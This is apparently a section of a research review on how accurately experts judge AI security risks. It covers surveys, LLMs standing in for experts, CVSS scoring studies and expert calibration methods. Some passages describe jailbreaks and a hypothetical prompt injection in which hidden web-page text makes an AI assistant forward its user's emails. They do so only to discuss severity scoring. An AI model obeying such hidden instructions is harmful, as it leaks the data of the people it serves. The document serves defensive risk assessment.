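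Overreliance on AI, which includes trusting a chatbot in a medical emergency, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. The whole panel ranked the concerns, while only participants who claimed expertise in overreliance (111 of the 272) rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap and don't choose between them. People may worry less about overreliance once they learn more about it, or the two questions may measure different things. Someone who knows the subject well could rate the harm as moderate and still put it among their top three concerns, perhaps for reasons that the severity scale doesn't capture. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because both the people and the question changed.

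Ranks can also make small differences look large. The five risks rated most severe all averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Attacks on AI systems were not in the top five on either list. Assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic measures against AI risks, the panel's average probability of catastrophe from these attacks was between 5% and 10%. This range follows from the published results, in which the average was at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five, which did not include attacks on AI systems. For weapons and cyberattacks, the category that includes attacks carried out *with* AI, the average was 12% under the same assumption and 21% without new measures.

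Even 5% is very high for a disaster on that scale, and there are several reasons not to treat it as a forecast. The category includes flaws in ordinary software tools and hardware as well as AML. The average can also be far from what a typical expert thinks. If ten of 103 experts said 60% and the other 93 said 1%, the average would be 6.7%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, particularly about the risks they work on.

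The measure of expertise was also generous. A total of 103 participants (38% of the panel) claimed expertise in attacks on AI systems. Participants made 2,296 claims of expertise across all 24 risks, an average of more than eight each. They needed relevant work experience or publications on AI risk, but nobody tested their knowledge of particular risks. Someone who writes AI security policy and someone whose job is to attack models could both have claimed the same expertise.

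None of the 14 supplementary files is dedicated to comparing participants by expertise. The demographic tables give participants' region, gender, type of employer and the risks they said they knew about, but not whether they trained in machine learning or security. A reanalysis therefore could not compare the two groups of specialists directly.

The data released by Saeri and colleagues could still show whether people who claimed to know about attacks on AI systems were more likely to choose them as a top concern, if the files link each person's claimed expertise to their top concerns. Everyone could choose these attacks, whether or not they claimed to know about them, so the 103 who did could be compared with the other 169. With about 15% of people choosing this risk, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly nine percentage points, so a gap as large as 25% against 10% would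 be clear. This would be a better test than comparing the two published rankings because both groups answered the same question.

### Language models in place of experts

Experts are hard to recruit, so researchers have tried asking language models to play them. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues wrote descriptions of five imaginary security experts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. The companion paper includes a similar description of a "red team operator", someone companies hire to attack them, who is practical and concerned with stealth.

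The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%, and because the quantities are multiplied together, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the researchers had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could.

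In an earlier experiment by the same team, simulated experts gave estimates close to those of the more cautious human experts. This isn't evidence that the simulated experts were right, because nobody knows whether the cautious human experts were right.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can stand in for experts in a survey about the use of AI in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for attacks. The researchers surveyed six professionals from such teams and asked six language models to answer as people with the same jobs and backgrounds. The models' answers were consistent but differed systematically from the professionals' answers, varying less and clustering around the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that such answers can help to try out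 a questionnaire but can't replace experts.

The comparison used only six people and older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. The survey also asked about working practices, not the probability of attacks. But a model's tendency to smooth over differences between people is a particular problem when the question is whether two groups differ. If a model were prompted to answer as a machine learning researcher and then as a security analyst, any gap between the answers would show how the model portrays these professions, and it could be larger or smaller than the real gap.

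### How to compare the two specialisms

To compare the two groups properly, researchers would have to ask people from both fields the same questions about the same AI systems. They would have to record each person's training and work, preferably with a short test of machine learning and security knowledge, and include some people who know both fields and some who know neither. They would also need to compare answers given before any discussion, because the malware workshop suggests that a few minutes of talk can create a gap or remove one. They should vary the order of the questions too, because the workshop's puzzles became steadily harder and some participants felt that this nudged their estimates upwards.

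The panel would have to be larger than previous panels on attack scenarios. In the workshop, the experts' estimates for the two hardest puzzles had standard deviations of about 12 and 18 percentage points before discussion. If the standard deviation is 15 points, researchers need about 35 people from each specialism to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Researchers recruited about one in five of the experts they approached for the ransomware study. At that rate, recruiting 70 participants would take more than 330 invitations. The questionnaire would also have to ask for far fewer than 50 estimates.

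It would also have to ask separately how likely someone is to try an attack and how likely the attempt is to work. Suppose a company asks two people about the risk that someone steals its model through queries this year (the figures are invented):

AI specialist: 2% chance of an attempt × 50% chance that it works = 1%

Security specialist: 10% chance of an attempt × 10% chance that it works = 1%

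An AI specialist and a security specialist can give the same overall estimate while disagreeing about both of its parts. Suppose each puts the risk that an attacker copies a model at 1%. The AI specialist thinks an attempt has a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of succeeding, while the security specialist puts both chances at 10%. The security specialist probably knows more about how likely an attempt is, and the AI specialist about how likely it is to succeed. Combining those two figures gives 10% × 50% = 5%, five times either specialist's overall estimate. Hired testers could then try to copy the model, which would show whether 50% or 10% is closer to the real chance of success.

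## Does security education make severity ratings more accurate?

In an experiment with 73 people, security students and security professionals rated the severity of software flaws more accurately than computer science students who had never studied security. The professionals did little better than the security students. All the flaws were in ordinary software, where researchers can compare people's ratings with reference scores. Attacks on AI have no equally settled scores, so the result applies to them only in part.

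### How CVSS builds a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard method for rating the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Merchants who accept credit cards must keep their systems free of flaws that score above 4 (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*).

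In version 3, which the experiment used, assessors answer separate questions about the flaw, and a formula calculates the score from their answers.

| Component | Question | Answers and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
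| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must someone other than the attacker do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information is lost? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How badly does the attack disrupt the service? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

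An eighth component, scope, records whether the flaw also endangers systems beyond the vulnerable program. If it doesn't, and the attack does at least some damage, the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability))

Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

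One example is CVE-2010-3974, a flaw in the Windows program for editing fax cover pages. An attacker can make a cover page file that runs the attacker's code when someone opens it. The CVSS Special Interest Group, the experts who develop CVSS, judged the attack vector local because the flaw takes effect when the program reads a file on the victim's computer. They judged the complexity low. The attacker needs no prior access, but a user has to open the file. Someone who can run code on the computer can read, change or delete what is on it, so all three losses are high.

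Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873

Score = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8

In CVSS, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. Allodi and colleagues published one randomly chosen member's answers for this flaw from each group. The scores in the last row were calculated with the formula, assuming that the flaw endangers nothing beyond the vulnerable program.

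| Component | Expert panel | Computer science student | Security student | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Network | Local | Local |
| Attack complexity | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | Low | Low | None |
| User interaction | Required | None | Required | None |
| Each of the three losses | High | Low | High | High |
| Score | 7.8 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

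The computer science student disagreed with the panel on every component but reported being confident. The official description of the flaw mentions "remote attackers", which may be why this student chose "network". The security student and the professional each made one mistake, but their ratings were still in the right severity band.

### Three groups, thirty flaws

Allodi and colleagues first described the experiment in a preprint, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), and published a revised account in 2020. They recruited 35 master's students in computer science at the University of Trento who had no security training, and 19 master's students in information security at the University of Milan who had three to four years of it. They also recruited 19 professionals from a security community in Italy, who had a median of six years' experience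 and had not specialised in security at university.

Everyone attended the same introductory seminar on CVSS. They then had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws, using only short descriptions of the flaws and a summary of the CVSS definitions. The flaws were drawn at random from 100 that the expert panel had used to develop the standard. The researchers left out the scope metric because even the panel disagreed about how to judge it. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the panel's.

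The table gives the average size of the errors in steps, so answering "none" where the panel said "high" counts as two. Complexity and user interaction have only two possible answers, so their averages are also the share of wrong answers. The last two columns compare each group's odds of making any error with those of the computer science students. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

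| Component | Computer science students | Security students | Professionals | Odds, security students | Odds, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.58* |
| Attack complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58* | 0.59* |
| Privileges required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.72* |
| User interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.36* |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41* | 0.39* |
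| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.46* | 0.47* |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.36* | 0.34* |

The odds take into account that the same person rated many flaws and that some flaws were harder than others, but they make the advantage look larger than it is. Allodi and colleagues write that people with security knowledge were 30% to 60% less likely to make an error. Those percentages are reductions in the odds of an error. On attack complexity, the computer science students were wrong 47% of the time, which is odds of 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.89. The security students were wrong 35% of the time, which is odds of 0.54. Their odds were about 40% lower, but their share of wrong answers was only a quarter lower. Elsewhere the researchers put the overall reduction in error rates at about 20%.

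That is a real advantage, but the trained groups were still often wrong. Random guessing would give 50% errors on complexity and user interaction. The computer science students barely beat that on either measure, and the security students barely beat it on user interaction. Even so, Allodi and colleagues found that the overall scores were only slightly off in all three groups. This is because most errors were only one step, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

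Security education helped most with judging how much harm an attack would do. Both groups of students knew what confidentiality and integrity meant, but the security students were better at working out how an attack could affect these properties.

Professional experience clearly helped only with user interaction, where the professionals were wrong 28% of the time and the security students 45%. One flaw was in a Microsoft Office component that an attacker could exploit through a web page. The professionals consistently recognised that a user had to load the page first. Allodi and colleagues suggest that the professionals knew this pattern from phishing attacks on their own organisations. Many students also mistook the long list of affected products for special conditions and rated the attack as complex, an error the professionals avoided.

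### Does the mix of skills matter more than years or degrees?

The 2018 preprint concludes that an assessor's mix of skills matters more than formal education or years of experience. That conclusion rests mainly on 357 ratings from the 13 of the 19 professionals who filled in a questionnaire about their background.

Professionals who rated themselves above novice level in attack techniques had about half the odds of error on attack vector (odds ratio 0.49) and less than half on attack complexity (odds ratio 0.42). Years of experience made no clear difference to those two ratings, but each additional year lowered the odds of error by 14% on user interaction and 20% on privileges required. None of the measured characteristics made a significant difference to judgements about the three losses.

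Different kinds of knowledge therefore seem to help with different parts of the rating, and a job advertisement asking for "ten years in security" may miss what a company needs. It is harder to argue that the mix of knowledge matters more than experience. If each additional year has the same effect, five more years would roughly halve the odds of error on user interaction (0.86⁵ = 0.47), which is about as much as knowledge of attacks reduces the odds of error on attack vector.

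The analysis also gave each characteristic a separate effect, so it did not test whether two skills together help more than the sum of the two, even though the conclusion is about combinations. It left out the professionals' education because education was too closely correlated with their other characteristics, so it can't show that education matters less. With 13 people, one unusually careful assessor could change the results noticeably.

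The 2020 article is more cautious in its main conclusions. It reports that security knowledge improves accuracy and that the professionals had no clear advantage over the security students. With 19 people in each of these groups, the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

### What the experiment can't separate

The security students had chosen their subject years earlier and studied at a different university from the other students, so they may have been more interested in the task or better prepared in other ways. Students in both groups volunteered, and the keener ones may have been more likely to take part. The professionals had signed up for a CVSS course, and about half of those who answered the questionnaire had already rated flaws with an earlier version of CVSS or another method. Their results therefore reflect some practice at similar tasks as well as general experience.

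Missing answers also complicate the comparison. The researchers discarded 266 of the 2,190 possible ratings because they were incomplete or invalid, and 188 of these came from the computer science students, seven of whom had run out of time. If people tended to skip the flaws they understood least, the true gap between the groups is larger than the published one.

The reference scores are the judgements of an expert panel. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge this and say no better benchmark exists. A participant who disagreed with the panel may occasionally have been right, and a security education may partly teach students to think as the panel does. Agreement with the panel is still useful if a company needs its ratings to match everyone else's, but it doesn't show that the assessor can predict how much damage an attack will do.

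Someone could fully understand an attack and still rate it incorrectly, because the correct CVSS rating can depend on convention. The CVSS documentation gives two examples in which a malicious image inside a PDF file lets an attacker run code. It rates the flaw in Adobe Acrobat as local, with a score of 7.8, and the one in the Chrome browser as network, with a score of 8.8. The ratings differ because Acrobat opens a file that another program has received, while Chrome receives the file directly.

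### Experienced users disagree too

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate four flaws each, from a set of eight that included these two. About 60% rated the Acrobat flaw "local" and 40% "network", while about 30% rated the Chrome flaw "local" and 70% "network". On scope, the component that Allodi and colleagues had left out, users split about 60 to 40 on each of the five flaws examined, and one participant compared asking ten people about scope to getting "10 coin tosses".

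Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them re-rated two flaws they had rated before. Of these 118 new ratings, 51 (43%) fell into a different severity band, and 68% of the 59 participants changed the band of at least one flaw. Some of this variation may come from participants deciding on a severity first and then choosing inputs to match it. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector just to get a low score for a problem that seemed minor.

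People who correctly answered more of seven test questions about the CVSS documentation also rated severity more accurately. Years of using CVSS and self-rated knowledge of the documentation did not predict accuracy. On the test, 57% thought that "availability" includes access to data, when it refers only to whether the service works. People who consulted the documentation while rating also did better, but 30% of participants had never read it.

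This supports testing people's knowledge instead of asking how much they know. However, Wunder and colleagues took their correct answers from the CVSS documentation, so the link between knowing the documentation and rating accurately was partly built into the study. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the differences between participants, and the researchers think unclear definitions are a bigger cause of inconsistency than assessors' backgrounds.

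The finding on years of experience does not quite contradict the experiment with professionals, because Wunder and colleagues measured an overall score on attack vector, user interaction and scope, while the earlier study found that experience helped only with user interaction and privileges. But 196 people are much better evidence than 13, so a large general benefit from years of practice now looks unlikely.

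Colleagues may catch some of these errors in daily work. More than half of the users said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores, but participants in both studies worked alone from short descriptions.

### Severity without likelihood

A CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage exploiting it could do. It leaves out how likely anyone is to try, so even a perfectly accurate score is not an estimate of risk, as FIRST emphasises. A flaw in a program that three companies use can score the same as one in a program that millions use.

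*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with other scoring systems, including EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. When the researchers sorted the scores into categories, CVSS and EPSS agreed no more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.00). The exact value depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between categories, but a "critical" rating alone isn't enough to infer that attackers will probably exploit a flaw.

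The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether security education improves estimates of how often attacks happen. The participants gave no probabilities, so nobody could test their calibration.

### Ratings of flaws in AI systems

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested whether independent experts would reproduce their severity ratings for threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They listed 48 threats, sorted them into severity bands using AIVSS, a scoring system designed for AI, and compared the bands with eight experts' ratings.

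Even close agreement in a test like this would not show that flaws in AI systems are easy to rate. Severity bands hide disagreements about components. In the fax example, scores of 7.3, 7.8 and 8.4 were all "high". Some agreement also comes from chance. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the high band in any version of the system. If the other 40 were all medium, two people assigning bands at random in those proportions would agree 72% of the time. The researchers also derived the bands they compared with the experts' ratings, so a match would show that the two sets of ratings were consistent, not that they were accurate.

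*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses language models to rate attacks on other language models with CVSS. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, Llama 3 answered that user interaction was required because the attacker has to interact with the model. This CVSS metric only covers interaction by people other than the attacker, and GPT-4o and Perplexity AI rated it correctly. The paper also gives two of the five final scores for these jailbreaks as 7.2 (high), but the CVSS formula gives 5.8 (medium) for their listed components.

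CVSS also fits some AI attacks poorly because the harm falls on people outside the system. If a jailbroken chatbot explains how to make a poison, its owner may lose no data and the service may keep working, so the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability could all be rated "none", giving a score of 0. Wunder and colleagues cite critics who similarly complained that CVSS ignores danger to patients when it is used for medical devices.

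Prompt injection fits better, but raters would still need new conventions. Take the earlier example of a web page whose hidden text makes an AI assistant forward its user's emails. Everyone agrees that the attack comes over the network and requires no prior access, that the loss of confidentiality is high, and that there is no other damage. They may still disagree about whether asking the assistant to summarise the page counts as user interaction. They may also disagree about complexity if the model obeys the instructions only some of the time. With scope unchanged, the scores are:

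| User interaction | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Required | 6.5 | 5.3 |

A security education would probably help with the first disagreement, because CVSS counts visiting a web page with malicious code as user interaction, and asking for a summary is similar. It would help less with the second, since judging how reliably the attack works requires knowledge of language models or a test of this one. Allodi and colleagues did not measure machine learning knowledge, so their experiment can't show how much it would add. Before the experiment could be repeated with AI flaws, a panel would need to settle cases like this one. Otherwise, participants could lose marks for choosing a different but equally defensible convention.

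## Which signs of expertise go with good calibration?

Companies tend to choose experts by their years of experience, qualifications or reputation. Researchers have mostly found these to be poor guides to how well people estimate, both in cyber security and in other fields. Testing experts on questions with known answers is more direct, but a short test can only identify people who badly misjudge how much they know.

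### Scoring an expert with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a method for scoring experts and combining their estimates. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) outlines the scoring and reviews attempts to test it. Researchers start by asking experts seed questions, whose answers only the researchers know. A panel on attacks on AI might be asked, "In our unpublished test, what percentage of 500 hidden instructions did this assistant follow?"

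The expert gives three values for each question. For example, an expert who answers 10%, 40% and 80% sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 10%, a 50% chance that it is below 40%, and a 95% chance that it is below 80%. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if the expert is calibrated, the true answers fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

With ten seed questions, a calibrated expert therefore expects 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers in the four intervals. Suppose an overconfident expert gets 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that only four answers lie within ranges that should have contained nine. To measure the mismatch, Cooke multiplies each observed share by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the expected share, and adds up the results:

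0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) = 0.75

This divergence would be 0 if the shares matched exactly. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic:

2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15

For a calibrated expert, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. The probability of a value of 15 or more is about 0.002, and this p-value is the calibration score of the expert being scored. A high score is good because it means a calibrated expert could easily have produced the same pattern.

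| Expert | Below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Always guesses too low | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.003 |

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because an answer can't be split in half. The expert who always guesses too low scores badly even though nine of the ten answers fall within the stated ranges, so the score can also be used to identify an adviser who underestimates every risk.

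An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be of any use. The information score corrects for this. It uses the same formula, but compares the probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% with the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the answer "10%, 40%, 80%" creates intervals that cover 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of the scale:

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.3) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.4) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.2) = 0.13

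The narrower answer "20%, 30%, 40%" scores 1.16.

An expert's weight in the final estimate is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose the well-calibrated expert in the table has an average information score of 0.13 and the very overconfident one has 1.16. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives about 0.108 and 0.002, so the well-calibrated expert gets about 98% of the weight despite giving much vaguer answers. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke sets the cut-off at the level where the panel's combined estimates score best on the seed questions.

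Security researchers have already used the method. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* combines experts' estimates for 24 scenarios in which an attacker tries to run their own code on someone else's machine.

Cooke prefers this approach to the Brier score, which can rank a badly calibrated expert above a perfectly calibrated one. He imagines two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is far too cautious: it always rains when they give more than 50% and never rains otherwise. On the Brier scale used earlier, where lower is better, the calibrated forecaster gets 0.17 and the cautious one gets 0.08. The cautious forecaster scores better because they separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly. Some users need this ability, called discrimination,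 more than calibration.

### Experience, self-rated skill and agreement

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, tested three signs of expertise on 271 people across four surveys, each on a different area of cyber security. They measured calibration by comparing people's estimates with actual observations, then checked whether better calibration went with experience, self-rated expertise or consensus (agreement with the other respondents).

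Neither experience nor self-proclaimed expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the group had a stronger correlation, averaging 0.407. Squaring this gives about 0.17, so agreement accounted for roughly a sixth of the variation in calibration.

The surveys could have missed a weak benefit of experience. If each had about 68 respondents, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.24 to be significant. But such a weak sign would be little help to a company choosing between two candidates. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable also tended to have more experience, so the two are not independent reasons to trust a candidate.

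But agreeing with the group is a good sign only if the group is roughly right. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the group was not roughly right.

### Fifteen experts before a cyber exercise

*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) reports estimates from 15 participants in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international defence exercise in which a team of 16 attackers tried to break into networks run by six defending teams. Before the exercise, the participants estimated the probability that an attack would succeed in each of eight scenarios. Only one scenario resembled the machines that the researchers could observe.

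The participants' average estimate for that scenario was 81%. During the exercise, the researchers counted 169 attempts on these machines, and 56 (33%) succeeded. The participants had also been slightly more confident in this estimate than in any of the other seven, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Individual estimates ranged from 50% to 99%. The person who said 50% was closest to the observed rate and furthest from the group's average. This person had 13 years of experience and rated their own expertise 3 out of 5, slightly below the average of 3.33. According to Holm and colleagues, many of the others looked like better experts on both measures.

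A single question cannot show whether anyone is well calibrated. The experts may also have been less wrong than they appear. In the scenario, the attacker had an ordinary user's access to the targeted service, which the real attackers did not always have. For an attacker without that access, the average estimate was 52%, closer to 33% but still too high.

Some participants may also have counted a series of tries as one attack, which would make the success rate 100%, since the attackers got into every type of machine at least once. The researchers counted attempts by grouping alarms from an intrusion detection program, so a different grouping rule would have changed the 33% too. Seed questions about attacks on AI would have to define an "attempt" much more strictly, for example as a single message to a chatbot.

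### Reputation, degrees and publications

Experts' colleagues might judge their ability better than the experts themselves do. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. At six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated how well they expected everyone, including themselves, to do on a set of factual questions. They then answered five to ten questions, discussed them, and answered again, much as in the IDEA protocol.

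Participants agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), even where most people had never met. In all six workshops, colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience.

These ratings said little about who would answer accurately. In the table, a negative correlation means that people with higher status made smaller errors.

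| Workshop | Participants | Status and error before discussion | Status and error after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the 12 correlations is significant, but most are negative. Pooling the six workshops gives a correlation of about −0.18 after discussion, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.01, so higher status may go with slightly better accuracy. A person's accuracy on five to ten questions also depends a lot on luck, which would hide part of any real link.

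Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications and track record are often poor guides to performance. Their evidence is indirect, because they correlated accuracy with status, and status was only weakly related to qualifications in four of the workshops. They also scored people's best guesses, so their results concern accuracy rather than calibration. An expert whose guesses are far off can still be well calibrated if their ranges are wide enough.

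*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports calibration for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Calibration did not clearly differ by age, type of employer, whether people had given expert advice on the reef before, or whether they had the title "Dr" or "Professor", the study's closest measure of education. The 54 people who had published at least one report or scientific paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

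Having published is therefore the only conventional sign of expertise with some support here. But the researchers compared seven characteristics on three measures of performance, so about one of the 21 comparisons would look significant by chance. Anyone with a single technical report also counted as published, so the result gives no reason to prefer someone with 50 papers to someone with five.

### Do those who know more also know how much they know?

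Most people are overconfident, at least when questions are hard. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that in typical experiments, people were right about 60% of the time when they were 70% sure of their answer, about 75% of the time when they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they were certain.

In a 1977 paper, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew more were better calibrated, up to a point. People who did badly on a task were especially overconfident. Calibration was best among people who got about 80% of the answers right, and people above that level tended to be underconfident. In general, people's confidence varied too little with how much they knew.

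For example, someone might feel 75% sure of their answers on average, whether the questions are hard or easy for them. If they get 60% right on a hard set, they are overconfident, and if they get 90% right on an easy set, they are underconfident, although their confidence has not changed.

Differences in question difficulty complicate any comparison between machine learning researchers and security specialists. Questions about how a model learns are easier for the researchers, who might look better calibrated on them without being better at judging their own limits. The same researchers might look badly overconfident on questions about how criminals choose targets. A fair test would include both kinds of question and report the results separately.

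*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were also at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers. A specialist's confidence is therefore some reason to believe an answer, but a client cannot rely on the specialist to sound doubtful when wrong.

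### Why feedback matters

Experience does improve judgement in some occupations. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasting, where they say feedback is quick, clear and personal. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will know by the end of that day whether it rained, and within a year can compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather.

Attacks on AI rarely provide such feedback. Suppose an adviser estimates the yearly risk of a backdoor in each of 20 systems, and the true risk is 1% for each. On average, one backdoor will occur every five years. An adviser who says 0.1% and another who says 2% will both see no backdoors in most years, and each can take that as confirmation. When a backdoor does occur, the owner may never notice it, so it may not correct either estimate.

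Testers get much better feedback on whether an attack works than on how many criminals are attempting it. Someone who attempts prompt injections all day sees within seconds whether each one succeeded. They could become well calibrated about success rates and still have no idea how many criminals are trying. If calibration depends on feedback, a company should ask candidates how often they have found out that an estimate was wrong, and on what kind of question, before it asks how many years they have worked.

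People can draw the wrong conclusion even from quick feedback. A penetration tester who gets into a machine on the fifth try may remember the success and forget the four failures. This might be one reason why participants in Baltic Cyber Shield overestimated the success of single attempts, although the study did not test it.

Feedback from real phishing attacks may also be why professionals clearly outperformed security students on only one part of the severity ratings, user interaction.

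Companies can get some feedback on experts' estimates by checking them against related facts. *Experiences from Using Indicators to Validate Expert Judgments in Security Risk Analysis (2012)* describes a project that compared experts' likelihood estimates with indicators. For instance, if an expert thinks outsiders are very unlikely to query a model, the company can count the accounts that have access to it. A high count would show that one of the expert's reasons was wrong, though it would not prove that an attack is likely.

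### Can people learn calibration?

Training can improve calibration, though perhaps only on questions like those in the training. In a 1980 study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

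This suggests that a company could get most of the benefit from one long session. The session should use questions about attacks on AI, because someone who has learned to be less certain about general knowledge may still be just as overconfident about evasion attacks. Larrick and Feiler similarly write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise transfers little from one field to another, so being good at escaping checkmate does not make someone good at detecting fraud.

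Structured discussion can improve estimates faster than private practice. In all six workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, participants' average accuracy improved substantially after they saw and discussed one another's answers. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could tell that the improvement was more than growing agreement. But participants answered the same questions both times, so the workshops don't show whether discussion would improve their answers to new questions.

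In every workshop except the one on risk analysis, the group's average answers after discussion were also about as accurate as those of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate. In the risk analysis workshop, the most highly regarded member came second among all participants and was slightly more accurate than the group's average answers. A company that cannot test its experts can therefore average the answers of several instead of guessing who is best.

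### Should the best scorers count for more?

Researchers disagree about whether unequal weights improve on a simple average. One objection is that ten seed questions are too few. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. Cooke calculates that the overconfident expert would get the higher calibration score by luck in 24% of cases with five questions and 14% with ten.

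It takes about 20 questions to tell these two experts apart reliably. If the overconfident expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, even 50 questions are not enough. Cooke replies that the method is meant to find large differences between experts, and it can do that. But a company would be wrong to treat a score of 0.6 as clearly better than one of 0.4.

Scores can also depend heavily on individual questions. In a study with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert had 77% of the weight. Leaving out a single question could lower this to 41% or raise it to 100%.

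It is harder to tell whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions that matter, whose answers nobody knows. Researchers have tested this by weighting experts by their performance on some seed questions and using those weights to combine their answers to the rest. Clemen (2008) left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance.

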